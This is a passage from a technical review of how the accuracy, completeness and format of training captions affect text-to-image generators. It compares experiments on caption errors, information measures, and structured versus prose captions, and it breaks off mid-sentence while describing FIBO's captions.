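They used about 8,000 photographs, each with a human-written caption for the whole scene and others for individual regions. A language model shortened every caption to at most 77 tokens. To raise recall, the researchers added up to three region captions to the main one. To lower precision, they replaced some sentences with versions in which the language model had changed facts or reshuffled words. They then fine-tuned PixArt-α, a generator that accepts long captions, on each of 20 combinations. The table gives average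 scores, multiplied by 100, on T2I-CompBench, which tests colours, shapes, textures, spatial relations and interactions between objects.

| Unaltered sentences | Main caption only | One region added | Two regions | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| 25% | 25.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| 50% | 28.3 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| 75% | 29.9 | 32.5 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| 100% | 32.0 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 34.7 |

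Altering every sentence in the best captions lowered the score by 4.7 points, while removing all three region captions lowered it by 2.7. The altered sentences were usually still mostly true, so a few wrong details lowered the score more than cutting the description to about a third of its length. Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than completeness.

The training objective suggests why false details in captions do more harm than missing ones. A missing detail only gives the generator one fewer example to learn from, while a false detail counteracts what it learns from correct captions.

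The table doesn't support a general preference for short, safe captions, though. Captions with three regions added and half of their sentences altered scored slightly higher than fully accurate captions of the main scene alone (32.4 against 32.0). On spatial relations, adding regions helped more than keeping every sentence accurate. Even entirely altered captions with three regions scored 17.3, against 15.1 for the accurate short ones.

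Cheng and colleagues also compared three real captioners on 118,000 COCO photographs. BLIP-2 named 2.1 things per caption and scored 0.93 out of 1 for accuracy, LLaVA named 4.9 and scored 0.91, and uform named 6.5 and scored 0.83. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored highest after fine-tuning on LLaVA's captions (38.4), followed by BLIP-2's (37.7) and uform's (37.1), and the order was the same for Stable Diffusion XL. BLIP-2's captions led to better results than uform's even though they named about a third as many things. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's, because the captioners differ in other ways and a version of LLaVA judged the accuracy of all three.

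### An experiment with exact error rates

Nobody knows the exact precision of captions for real images. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Moving Alphabet* by training video generators on computer-drawn letters moving across a black background. Their program had the exact colour, size, font, position and speed of each letter, so it could write perfect captions and then falsify or delete a chosen share of the claims. The team trained 35 generators, one for each combination of seven levels of precision and five of recall, and tested each with complete, accurate prompts.

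When the training captions were complete and correct, the letters had the requested colour 95% of the time. When half of the claims were false, this fell to 21%, and when 70% were false, it fell to 8%, no better than picking one of the ten colours at random. Deleting claims did not cause such a large drop, because the colours that remained in the captions were all correct.

The generators did worse than the captions alone would predict. If half the colour words are right and the errors are random, a perfect learner would produce the requested colour half the time, but the measured rate was 21%. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. In scenes with several letters, the test checks the colour where each letter should be, and a generator trained on false positions may have put the letter somewhere else.

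The team also compared the generated letters with the correct video pixel by pixel, using a score in decibels that is higher for a closer match. On this score, false and missing claims did similar damage, lowering it from 12.3 to 4.3 when 70% of claims were false and to 4.8 when 70% were missing. Most of the damage from false claims came at low error rates, with the score dropping from 12.4 to 6.6 as precision fell from 99% to 95%. Small error rates add up in long captions. Each scene has one to three letters with seven attributes each, so if every attribute has a 5% chance of being wrong, only about half of the captions are entirely right.

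Zheng and colleagues also removed one attribute from every caption. When the captions never mentioned colour, each generator became biased towards certain colours, which varied with the random starting point of its training. Removing the direction of movement had little effect on it, because the captions still gave each letter's start and end positions. An omission therefore does less harm when the rest of the caption implies the missing fact.

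Other evidence suggests that a few errors may even help. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced errors by swapping captions between images or having GPT-4 rewrite them, and found that a small amount of error improved the models. The two findings can both be true if they concern different qualities, since a generator can produce better-looking images overall while matching its captions less well. In Na and colleagues' experiment, too, wrong labels harmed the match between images and labels far more than image quality.

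### Choosing the captioner

Real captioners make enough mistakes for this to matter. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024), Yu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o list the objects in captions of 1,000 images and check whether each was in the image. GPT-4o marked as absent 17% of the objects in LLaVA's captions and 20% of those in captions from another open model, Share-Captioner. The images' original short texts were no more accurate, at 19%. But the synthetic captions mentioned an average of 6.5 objects, compared with 2.1 in the original texts, so they averaged more than one absent object each, compared with 0.4.

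*HalDec-Bench* (2025), a test of methods for detecting false captions, found that most captioners make more mistakes on illustrations and images of text than on photographs of buildings or scenery. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences of a caption, probably because the first sentence describes the whole image and the next ones go into detail. Synthetic captions are therefore least reliable in the details that make them useful.

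Zeng and colleagues tested how much the choice of captioner affects the generator. They had five Qwen vision-language models, which take images and text and write text, describe the same 13.7 million images from ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet. The largest captioner had 30 billion parameters. They then trained the same kind of generator on each set of captions. The choice of captioner made a substantial difference on DPG-Bench and on PRISM-Bench, which also rates how attractive the images are. It made little difference on a test of producing writing in images, but all of the generators did poorly on that test because few of the training images contain writing.

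Since the images were the same, the differences must come from the captions or from chance. But the captions that produced better generators also tended to be longer, and Zeng and colleagues did not measure how accurate they were. The better captioners may have made fewer mistakes, described more of each image, or both.

### Auditing the captions themselves

A developer can also check captions before training anything. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares caption sets by the claims in the first 64 words of each caption. The limit stops a set from scoring well just because its captions are long.

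A large Qwen model reads those words without seeing the image and splits them into single claims. "A white bathtub on a wooden floor", for instance, contains claims about the objects, their colour and material, and where the bathtub stands. There are eight types of claim: objects, attributes, relations, counts, style, camera, lighting and visible writing. Two judges, the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4, then look at the image without the caption and answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" for each claim. The audit reports the average number of supported claims per caption and the unsupported share,

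$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(c,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[\,|\phi(c)|\,]},$$

where u(c, x) is the number of claims in caption c that a judge rejects for image x, and |φ(c)| is the number of claims in the caption. An "uncertain" answer counts as neither supported nor unsupported.

Oh and colleagues applied this to about 5,000 captions from each of eight sets, seven public and one new set of their own. Recap-DataComp comes from Li, Tu and colleagues' recaptioning of 1.3 billion images, and Danbooru consists of anime drawings. The last column shows how many captions open with a stock phrase such as "The image shows".

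| Caption set | Claims in first 64 words | Unsupported, Qwen judge (%) | Unsupported, Gemma judge (%) | Stock opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp | 10.4 | 17.7 | 21.9 | 0.4 |
| Danbooru-Florence | 8.2 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 77.3 |
| PD12M | 9.8 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 100.0 |
| LAION-pop-Llama | 11.9 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| PixelProse | 12.6 | 12.9 | 16.1 | 100.0 |
| CC12M-LLaVA-NeXT | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
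| CC12M-Qwen3-VL (short) | 6.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Oh and colleagues' set | 14.3–15.2 | 3.0–5.8 | 6.0–9.4 | 1.3–2.3 |

Only the three sets above the bottom row describe the same images, so comparisons between other rows are rough. About a fifth of the claims in Recap-DataComp's captions were false, yet generators trained on them followed detailed prompts better than generators trained on scraped text. The sharp drop at 95% precision in the moving-letter experiment therefore can't apply directly to real images.

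Across the public sets, the judges rejected 31–35% of claims about visible writing, 25–30% of counts and 14–19% of relations, but only 7–10% of claims that an object was present. So captioners are weakest at several things that generators also do poorly. The two judges disagreed most often about counts and writing, so those figures are less certain.

Stock openings in captions come partly from the captioner's instructions. For PixelProse, these included starting with "This image displays:". Such phrases take up space without describing anything, and people rarely type them into a generator. A generator might come to depend on them, as Betker and colleagues feared would happen with other habits of their captioner, but the audit can't show whether it does.

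### The instruction or the captioner?

To isolate the effect of the instruction, Oh and colleagues gave one captioner, a Qwen3.5 model, two instructions for the same images. The plain instruction, which they took from Recap-DataComp, was to write a detailed caption that is "as descriptive as possible". Their own instruction was to write in the order of a typical prompt, starting with the main subject or action and moving on to setting, materials, lighting and camera framing, and not to comment on the picture as a photograph.

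Li, Tu and colleagues had used the plain instruction with an older captioner, so we can also use the results to compare captioners given the same instruction. The table covers images from the DataComp collection, and each pair of figures gives the Qwen judge's result first, then the Gemma judge's.

| Captioner | Instruction | Claims | Supported claims | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' (2024) | Plain | 10.4 | 8.5 / 8.0 | 17.7 / 21.9 |
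| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Plain | 11.0 | 10.6 / 10.1 | 2.6 / 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Prompt order | 14.6 | 13.9 / 13.1 | 3.6 / 8.0 |

Changing the captioner removed most of the false claims but hardly affected the number of claims. Changing the instruction added 3.7 claims per caption and slightly raised the share that were false. About 40% of the total gain in supported claims came with the new captioner and 60% with the new instruction. The split is approximate because the image samples were not identical and many of the older captions ended before the 64-word limit.

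The limit also favours the new instruction. On another collection, captions averaged 328 words under the plain instruction and 187 under the new one. The plain instruction's captions often began with phrases such as "This is a richly detailed", and they may have stated many of the same facts after the 64th word. For a generator that reads the whole caption, the difference could be much smaller than in the table.

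Seven volunteers checked a sample of claims without knowing which caption set each came from. They rejected the claim in 0 of 111 judgments for Oh and colleagues' captions, 2 of 47 for LLaVA-NeXT and 6 of 39 for PixelProse. The automatic judges ranked the three sets in the same order. But the samples are small, and the volunteers were uncertain about roughly a fifth of the claims.

Oh and colleagues did not train a generator, so their audit measures errors in the training captions, not in a generator's output. It also checks only what captions state, so a caption that leaves out half of the picture can get a perfect accuracy score. The short Qwen3-VL captions have the lowest error rate in the audit partly because they state so little.

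### Cropping and writing several captions

Many generators train on square images cut from the centre of a larger picture. If the captioner is given the whole picture, cropping can make an accurate caption false. For example, the caption may mention a dog at the edge of the picture, and the generator then trains on that caption with an image from which the dog has been cropped.

Captioning the cropped images instead of the full ones made little difference in Zeng and colleagues' test. Captions of the cropped images gave a DPG-Bench score of 83.7 and a PRISM-Bench score of 50.8, while captions of the full images gave 83.2 and 51.3. The researchers treat the two as equivalent and crop first because it makes captioning faster. Their test also shrank the larger cropped images to 512 pixels, so the captioner may have lost some fine detail even though its captions matched the crops better. Average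 scores could also hide an effect on objects near the edge of the frame.

Writing five captions per image instead of one raised the PRISM-Bench score from 50.8 to 51.9 and left the DPG-Bench score almost unchanged, at 83.6. The benefit was larger when the researchers trained on fewer images. Several captions can mention different details, and they may also dilute occasional errors, such as a nonexistent lamp mentioned in only one of the five. They can't correct an error the captioner makes every time, such as calling every orange mug red.

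### Filtering out mistakes

Developers often use a measure such as the CLIP score to discard captions that match their images poorly. This removes captions that belong to a different picture, but a long caption with one invented object can still score well. In Yu and colleagues' data, the synthetic captions had higher CLIP scores than the original texts, even though both had about the same share of invented objects.

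Yu and colleagues therefore tried to find individual doubtful words. They had a vision-language model estimate how likely each word was from the preceding text, without the image. Words that are easy to guess this way are more likely to be invented, because the captioner may have based them on common word patterns rather than on the image. The researchers gave these words less influence on the generator during training, which worked better than deleting them. They report better images and prompt adherence, but the paper is marked as work in progress, and the method misses many errors because the scores of invented and genuine words overlap heavily.

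When the facts are available, giving them to the captioner is more reliable. For two collections of images containing text, Zeng and colleagues had a record of the exact wording and included it in the instruction, so the captioner didn't have to read it from the picture. A botanical archive could supply species names in the same way.

Correcting mistakes after training is harder. In the moving-letter experiment, stronger guidance improved prompt adherence somewhat at every level of caption quality. Further training on a small set of accurate captions recovered at most 55% of the lost pixel accuracy, and that was for generators whose original captions had only moderate errors.

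## Does a longer caption teach the generator more?

A longer caption can add facts about an image or repeat facts it has already stated. Its length can therefore grow faster than its caption information, which is how much it tells about its particular image. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed research group measured the information in 15 caption formats, trained a generator on each, and found that training loss followed information rather than length. They also concluded that "prose does not scale" and that structured captions are the way to further gains, but their data support the first conclusion much better than this one.

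### Why information should lower the loss

During training, the generator has to use the caption to predict whatever the noise hides. Of the 10,000 mugs in the earlier example, 30% are red and the rest are white, which we can code as 1 and 0. If the noise hides the colour and the caption is only "mug", the best prediction is the average, 0.3, and the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the caption names the colour, the error falls to zero. A caption that mentions the mug five times without naming its colour leaves the error at 0.21.

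Information theory has a general version of this:

$$H(x\mid c)=H(x)-I(x;c).$$

The uncertainty about image x that remains after reading caption c equals the original uncertainty minus the information the image and caption share. This equation doesn't predict how far a real generator's loss will fall. Nobody can calculate the shared information exactly for real images, so Chen and colleagues used two approximate measures.

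### Two measures of caption information

The first measure, Grounded Perplexity Gain (GPG), uses a vision-language model as a judge. The judge estimates how likely each token of the caption is, given the tokens before it, once with the image and once without. If seeing the image makes a word much more likely, the word carries information about that image. The formula is

$$\mathrm{GPG}(c,x)=\sum_t m_t\Big[\log p_M(c_t\mid x,c_{<t})-\log p_M(c_t\mid \varnothing,c_{<t})\Big].$$

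Here c_t is the caption's t-th token, c_{<t} is the text before it, and p_M is the probability the judge M assigns. The symbol ∅ now stands for a missing image. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens that describe the image and 0 for JSON punctuation and stock phrases.

Suppose the caption is "a red mug on a wooden table", and the judge gives these invented probabilities. (The image hardly affects "a" and "on", so the table omits them.)

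| Word | Probability without the image | Probability with the image | Gain (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| mug | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 |
| wooden | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| table | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The caption's GPG is about 8.1. If it described the mug as blue, and the image lowered the probability of "blue" from 0.05 to 0.01, that word would contribute −1.6 and the total would be 3.6. If the caption continued with "rests on the table's wooden surface", the judge could predict most of those words from the earlier ones, so they would add almost nothing.

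Effective Detailness (ED), the second measure, combines caption precision and caption recall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro lists what it can see in the image, about 100 items on average, without reading the caption. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then lists what the caption states and matches the two lists. Only attributes, such as colours and materials, count towards the score. If P is the share of the caption's attributes that the image supports and R is the share of the image's attributes that the caption states, then

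$$\mathrm{ED}=F_{0.5}(P,R)=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}.$$

ED is a weighted average of precision (P) and recall (R) that counts precision more heavily. For an image with 30 attributes, a short caption that states ten and gets nine right has P = 0.9 and R = 0.3, so its ED is 0.64. A longer caption that states 20 and gets 18 right scores 0.82. One that states 30 and gets 18 right scores 0.60, less than the short caption, even though it correctly describes twice as many attributes.

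### Fifteen caption formats

To make the captions, the researchers first built a detailed record of each image. A vision-language model described the whole scene and then a close-up of each object, while specialist models estimated people's poses and each object's distance and outline. A final pass combined the results into JSON with named fields.

Six of the 15 formats come directly from this record. The simplest keeps only the basic fields, and each of the others adds one more group. Three formats replace the bounding boxes, which give each object's position as coordinates, with positions on a grid. Three more remove one group of fields from the full record. The last three are prose captions of increasing length, which a model wrote from the same evidence.

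Chen and colleagues trained one generator on each format. All 15 runs started from the same version of BAGEL, a 7-billion-parameter model that can both read and generate images, and used the same images and settings. The researchers compared the losses after 28.4 billion image tokens and measured GPG and ED on a shared set of 30,000 images.

| Caption format | GPG | ED | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
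| Prose, shortest | 106.3 | 0.759 | 0.4452 |
| Prose, middle | 110.1 | 0.751 | 0.4454 |
| Prose, longest | 112.5 | 0.754 | 0.4454 |
| Structured, basic fields | 111.6 | 0.749 | 0.4466 |
| … plus bounding boxes | 128.3 | 0.759 | 0.4438 |
| … plus scene context | 141.5 | 0.772 | 0.4428 |
| … plus dynamic attributes | 164.8 | 0.793 | 0.4407 |
| … plus depth and relationships | 191.8 | 0.819 | 0.4384 |
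| … plus photography (full record) | 210.5 | 0.833 | 0.4370 |
| Full record without scene | 168.5 | 0.799 | 0.4405 |
| Full record without boxes | 204.7 | 0.807 | 0.4384 |
| Full record without relationships | 207.2 | 0.808 | 0.4371 |
| 3×3 grid instead of boxes | 151.0 | 0.778 | 0.4429 |
| 5×5 grid instead of boxes | 152.2 | 0.785 | 0.4421 |
| 9×9 grid instead of boxes | 154.4 | 0.787 | 0.4409 |

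Two simple formulas fit these results closely:

$$\text{loss}=0.4549-0.0000845\cdot\mathrm{GPG},\qquad \text{loss}=0.4200\cdot\mathrm{ED}^{-0.2073}.$$

Loss has a correlation of −0.984 with GPG and −0.971 with ED, the latter on logarithmic scales. An extra 100 points of GPG corresponds to a loss about 0.0085 lower, and a 10% higher ED corresponds to a loss about 2% lower. Loss varies by only about 2% across the whole table, presumably because much of it comes from fine visual detail that no caption describes.

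The three prose runs show most clearly that length alone doesn't help. Their captions got longer, but their ED and loss hardly changed. Their GPG rose slightly, perhaps because it is a sum over tokens and so tends to grow with length.

### How well do the measures predict?

If the formulas hold for new caption formats, a developer could compare formats without training a generator on each. The researchers tested this by fitting the formulas to nine formats (the three prose formats and the six that add fields step by step) and predicting the loss for six others. The average error was 0.0005 with GPG and 0.0008 with ED, both lower than the error of about 0.0025 from guessing the mean loss of the nine every time.

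All six predicted formats were structured captions made from the same records as those used for fitting, so the test can't show whether the formulas would hold for a different kind of caption, such as prose that states many more facts. Each format also had only one training run. Within a run, the average loss varied by 0.0001 to 0.0005 between blocks of the final stretch, so differences of that size between formats mean little.

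The researchers also chose some details of both measures while working on this same set of runs. For ED, the formula with the precision-weighted score accounts for 94% of the variation in loss (on logarithmic scales), but this falls to 54% if precision and recall count equally and to 31% if recall counts more. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that false details do more harm than missing ones, but the close fit also partly reflects the choice of weighting.

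GPG's results were more stable when the researchers changed its judge. Six other vision-language models gave correlations between −0.91 and −0.996, though one of them gave +0.23 until the researchers converted the bounding boxes to the coordinate system it normally uses.

All three grid formats had a higher loss than the full record without boxes, and their GPG was at least 50 points lower. This is surprising, because a rough position should give the generator more information than no position. The grid formats probably differ from the full record in more than how they represent positions.

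### Does a lower loss help users?

A richer caption makes each training example easier to predict, which can lower the loss. The lower loss shows that the generator learned to use the extra text, but it doesn't show that users get more of what they ask for. A generator could do very well with 1,000-token captions and no better than before with a short prompt like "a red mug".

To test the generated images, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro expand each user prompt into a full structured caption. They then deleted fields from it to match each level of training detail and gave the result to the generator trained at that level. The GenEval 2 scores are geometric means. For the last column, GPT-5.4 compared each generator's images for 150 prompts with those from the generator trained on only basic fields. The column shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

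| Fields added | Average tokens | GenEval 2 | Net preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fields | 447 | 46.79 | – |
| Bounding boxes | 542 | 48.65 | 8.0 |
| Scene context | 647 | 49.72 | 17.3 |
| Dynamic attributes | 803 | 52.94 | 22.7 |
| Depth and relationships | 1,062 | 55.16 | 24.7 |
| Photography | 1,374 | 57.70 | 26.0 |

Tripling caption length was associated with a GenEval 2 score almost 11 points higher. The one-to-three-point gain at each increase in length is close to the random error that *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimated for this kind of score, but the total gain is much larger than that error.

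However, the test captions became more detailed along with the training captions, so the generator trained on full records also received the fullest description of what to draw. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Gemini's extra detail in the test captions rather than from training. Giving all six generators the same prompts would have separated the two effects, although generators trained on sparse captions would then have received fields that were missing from their training data.

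The fields that lowered the loss most were not the ones that raised the GenEval 2 score most. In a separate comparison, removing scene context from the full record raised the loss by 0.0035, more than removing any other group of fields. Removing the bounding boxes raised it by 0.0014, while removing depth, relationships, or atmosphere and lighting raised it by less than 0.0002 each. But adding scene context raised the GenEval 2 score by only about one point, the smallest step in the table. Backgrounds affect the loss because they fill much of an image, but GenEval 2 mostly tests particular objects, counts and relations. A developer who picked fields only by their effect on the loss could leave out some that users care about.

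Adding both depth and relationships to the simpler captions lowered the loss by 0.0023, but removing either one from the full record barely changed the loss. Each may imply much of what the other states, as positions implied direction in Zheng and colleagues' moving-letter captions.

### Retraining the same generator on prose

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared structured captions with prose directly. They retrained Qwen-Image, a larger and stronger generator than BAGEL, once with each kind of caption, using the same images and amount of training. Each version had its own prompt-writing model, which turned a user's request into the kind of caption that version was trained on. Both prompt-writing models were trained in the same way. The first row of the table shows Qwen-Image without this retraining, using its developers' own prompt rewriting.

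| System | GenEval 2, geometric mean | GenEval 2, simple average | DPG-Bench | CoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image with official prompt rewriting | 52.8 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 74.7 |
| Retrained on prose | 56.2 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 76.1 |
| Retrained with structured captions | 72.5 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |

Retraining on prose raised the GenEval 2 score by 3.4 points, and the version trained on structured captions scored another 16.3 points higher, so extra training can't explain the advantage of structured captions. The 16.3-point gap is in the geometric mean, which falls sharply when a prompt has even one failed element. The simple averages differ by only about six points. The geometric mean matters more for a user who needs every part of a long request to be right.

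The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the generator, because the prompt-writing models also differed. On CoReBench prompts that test composition by listing many objects, attributes, relations or words, the structured version averaged 84.8 against 80.8 for prose. The gap was wider on prompts that test reasoning by requiring a model to work out what the image should show, where the averages were 85.4 and 73.8. The prompt-writing model presumably does most of that reasoning, so a good part of the advantage may come from better planning before the generator starts.

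Another comparison in the study suggests that the format of the prompt matters little by itself. Four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each expanded the same requests as both prose and structured captions. A single Qwen-Image generator, trained on both formats, then made images from them. Structured captions raised the net preference score by only 1.3 to 2 points and slightly lowered the DPG-Bench score for all four models. So if structured captions produce a better system, the benefit must come mainly from training on them.

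### Did the prose contain the same facts?

According to the appendix, a model wrote the prose captions from the evidence behind the JSON record, not from the finished record itself. This evidence included descriptions of the scene and each object, pose drawings, depth estimates and outlines. The researchers told the model to keep all the objects and image-specific facts and to write to a target length. The extra words in longer captions came from elaboration and connecting phrases.

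The prose writer therefore had access to the same facts, but the captions did not state all of them. By the study's measures, the longest prose caption had a GPG of 112.5 and an ED of 0.754, compared with 210.5 and 0.833 for the full structured caption. The real GPG gap could be larger, because the scoring left out the structured captions' overall lighting, style and photography fields but kept the full text of the prose.

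Bounding boxes explain little of this gap, since removing them lowered GPG by only 5.8 points, while removing scene context lowered it by 42. Much of what the structured captions added was thus ordinary description, such as scene context, that prose captions could have contained.

Chen and colleagues tested richer content and better organisation together, so their results can't show which one mattered. They acknowledge that they didn't isolate the effect of JSON.

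A few formats had similar amounts of information, which allows a rough comparison of prose and structure. The structured caption with only basic fields had about the same GPG as the longest prose caption (111.6 and 112.5), but its loss was 0.0013 higher, which favours prose. The structured caption with bounding boxes had the same ED as the shortest prose caption (0.759), but its loss was 0.0014 lower, which favours structure. These differences are small and in opposite directions, and with one run per format and imperfect measures, they don't show that either format is better.

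### Does prose scale?

The claim that prose does not scale rests on three kinds of evidence, all concerning longer versions of the same description. The first is that losses hardly differed across the three prose runs.

For the second, the researchers gave five existing generators progressively longer prose prompts and had a vision-language model compare the images with those from each generator's shortest prompt. All five did worse with the longest prompts than with the shortest. One, FLUX.1 Dev, cuts off its input after 512 tokens. A generator that the researchers trained on the same prose captions improved slightly as prompts got longer, then levelled off.

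In the third test, the researchers had one generator reconstruct a single photograph from four prose captions of different lengths, all covering the same 39 objects and 11 relationships. Longer captions did not bring the images closer to the original, but restoring fields to a structured caption did.

Together these results are good evidence against padding captions, since a generator can't learn a mug's colour from a more elaborate sentence that doesn't mention it. But the results don't test prose that adds new facts, which helped in earlier experiments. Cheng and colleagues' generator improved when they added accurate region descriptions to its captions, and Segalis and colleagues got more of the requested objects with long prose captions than with short ones. Both experiments used far less text than 1,374 tokens, so such prose could still stop helping at greater lengths.

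Very long prose may also be harder for a generator to use. If a caption mentions 39 objects, the reader has to work out which colour, position and action belong to each one. Named fields keep each object's details together, which could plausibly help a text encoder too. Testing this requires captions that give the same facts in different arrangements.

### Changing only the order

For *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) selected 19 million large images from a cleaned version of LAION. They had a captioner describe each image in four numbered sentences on its subject, setting, aesthetics and camera view. They then made a second set of captions by randomly shuffling the sentences within each caption.

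They reasoned that a generator trained on captions whose sentences vary in order has to use some of its capacity to learn that the order doesn't matter. Four sentences can appear in 24 orders with the same meaning. With a fixed order, the generator can use that capacity to learn what the words mean.

The researchers fine-tuned two generators, PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 2, on each set. Two vision models each scored the images by estimating the probability that an image showed what its caption described.

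| Generator | Caption order | LLaVA judge | InstructBLIP judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | Fixed | 0.8630 | 0.8327 |
| PixArt-Σ | Shuffled | 0.8563 | 0.8303 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Fixed | 0.8280 | 0.8140 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Shuffled | 0.8120 | 0.8010 |

The fixed order scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.016. Because the long fine-tuning could oversaturate the colours, Merchant and colleagues also ran shorter trials of 300 steps on Stable Diffusion 2, where the advantage was 0 to 0.003. They call the improvements significant, but they report no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance. If the test captions were all in the fixed order, the generators trained on that order also benefited from a familiar format.

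These results suggest that consistent order helps a little at most. They don't settle whether named fields are better than prose, because both sets used numbered sentences, and even a shuffled caption kept related facts together in one sentence. The captions were also short compared with a 1,374-token record, so there was less to keep in order. The researchers adjusted generators already trained on other captions, so the experiment can't show how a fixed order would affect a generator trained on it from the start.

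A fixed order could also have a drawback that this test doesn't measure. People write prompts in many orders, and a generator trained on only one may handle the others less well.

### Do named fields make captioners omit less?

Structured captions may help mostly because the captioner writes down more. Someone describing a kitchen in a paragraph can stop after the table and chairs, but someone filling in a form with fields for lighting and background has to describe those too.

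NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* reports that free-form captions were usually accurate about what they mentioned but left out important details in complex scenes. To measure this, the researchers built a test from images and videos that are hard to caption. A vision-language model measured precision by splitting each caption into single claims and checking them against the image or video. A language model measured recall by checking how many facts from a human-curated list appeared in the caption. The paper reports that structured captions improved recall significantly and kept precision high.

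The report describes this test without giving scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Besides using fields, the captioning pipeline described each image region by region, and NVIDIA fine-tuned its own captioners on structured examples. Either of these could have raised recall even if the captioner had written prose.

The fields cover details that a captioner would rarely include otherwise. Each subject has entries for its location, relative size, orientation and pose, and entries for people can include the number of arms, hands and fingers. But a form can also lead a captioner to invent details. For example, it may write "10" in the field for fingers even when the person's hands aren't visible. NVIDIA says it trained its own captioners partly to prevent invented or missing fields. Chen and colleagues used specialist models for pose and geometry because a general vision-language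 model was less reliable at telling the left side of a body from the right and at judging exact positions.

If named fields help mainly by making the captioner more thorough, developers could use them while writing a caption and then turn the result into prose for training. *VIVECaption* (2026), a study of how to improve captions, prefers structured captions partly because turning fields into prose is easier than dividing prose into fields. Alibaba's Wan Team already trains on both JSON captions and prose made from completed fields. Chen and colleagues did not include such prose in their comparison. Training a generator on their full records rewritten as sentences, with every fact kept, would show whether the 16-point advantage on GenEval 2 came from the additional facts or from the format.

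## Can a user change one detail and keep the rest?

A structured caption holds more facts and also gives users separate fields to edit. Someone who likes a picture but wants the mug in a different colour can change that field and generate the picture again. This gives the user fine control only if the surrounding objects, lighting and camera angle stay the same.

### A worked example

A short structured caption for a picture of a mug might read:

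```json
{
  "summary": "A mug and an open book on a wooden table",
  "objects": [
    {"name": "mug", "colour": "black", "material": "glazed ceramic", "location": "centre"},
    {"name": "open book", "location": "left of the mug"}
  ],
  "background": "plain grey wall",
  "lighting": {"conditions": "soft daylight", "direction": "from the left"},
  "camera_angle": "eye level"
}
```

A user changes "black" to "white" and generates the image again with the same random seed, the number that determines the starting noise.

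| Part of the picture | What should happen | Does the caption state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the mug | Turns white | Yes, in the edited field |
| Reflections of the mug and light bouncing off it | Change to match | No |
| Material and location of the mug | Stay the same | Yes |
| Book, wall, lighting and camera angle | Stay the same | Yes |
| Direction of the handle, grain of the table, words in the book | Stay the same | No |

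The details in the last row are the hardest to preserve. The caption doesn't mention the handle, so only the shared starting noise and the network's response to it can keep the handle pointing the same way.

Some edits also affect more than one field. If the summary included "a black mug", it would contradict the new colour. In Chen and colleagues' format, a specific field overrides the general summary when the two conflict. Moving an object may mean updating the position of the object it was next to.

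### Why stating every detail could help

When a prompt leaves out a detail, the generator fills it in with whatever usually accompanies the rest of the prompt. For a mug whose lighting ℓ the prompt doesn't state,

$$p(x\mid \text{white mug})=\sum_{\ell}p(\ell\mid \text{white mug})\;p(x\mid \text{white mug},\ell).$$

Suppose 80% of the white mugs in the training images are in bright light, but only 30% of the black ones are. If a generator has learned these proportions perfectly, changing "black mug" to "white mug" in the prompt raises the share of brightly lit images from 30% to 80%. The lighting therefore has to change in at least half of the images, even if the user keeps the same seeds.

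If the training captions always state the lighting, the user can keep the lighting fixed by asking for "white mug, dim light". A fifth of the white mugs in the training images were in dim light, so the generator was trained on the combination and can learn what each phrase does.

Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of this argument in *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*. They point out that ordinary synthetic captions mention lighting or composition only when the captioner happens to include them, and argue that a generator trained on such incomplete text often learns to ignore instructions. This doesn't quite follow from the training objective, since using the words in a caption still lowers the loss even when other details are missing.

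Separate caption fields can't teach the generator to distinguish features that always occur together in the images. If every white mug were brightly lit and every black one dimly lit, the generator could fit its training data equally well by linking the brightness to "white" or to "bright light". It would have to learn the difference from other objects, such as white cars at night.

In *CoInD* (2025), diffusion models trained on every combination of attributes, even in unequal numbers, accurately produced the combinations requested. Models trained on only some combinations did poorly on the rest. In *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025), models trained without images of blond women sometimes gave them beards. Both papers propose the same remedy, a training method that explicitly pushes the attributes towards independence, so they are not separate confirmations.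 But they suggest that the choice of training images, like the choice of captions, limits fine control.

### FIBO's captions

Gutflaish and colleagues built FIBO, an 8-billion-parameter image generator trained entirely on long structured captions. They work at Bria AI, which offers the model's weights free only for non-commercial use and sells FIBO to businesses. Bria AI's *Image Generation* page advertises that the model separates more than 100 visual attributes, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim about changing a single attribute.

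The training set has 120 million licensed images. Google's Gemini 2.5 captioned them by filling in a fixed form:

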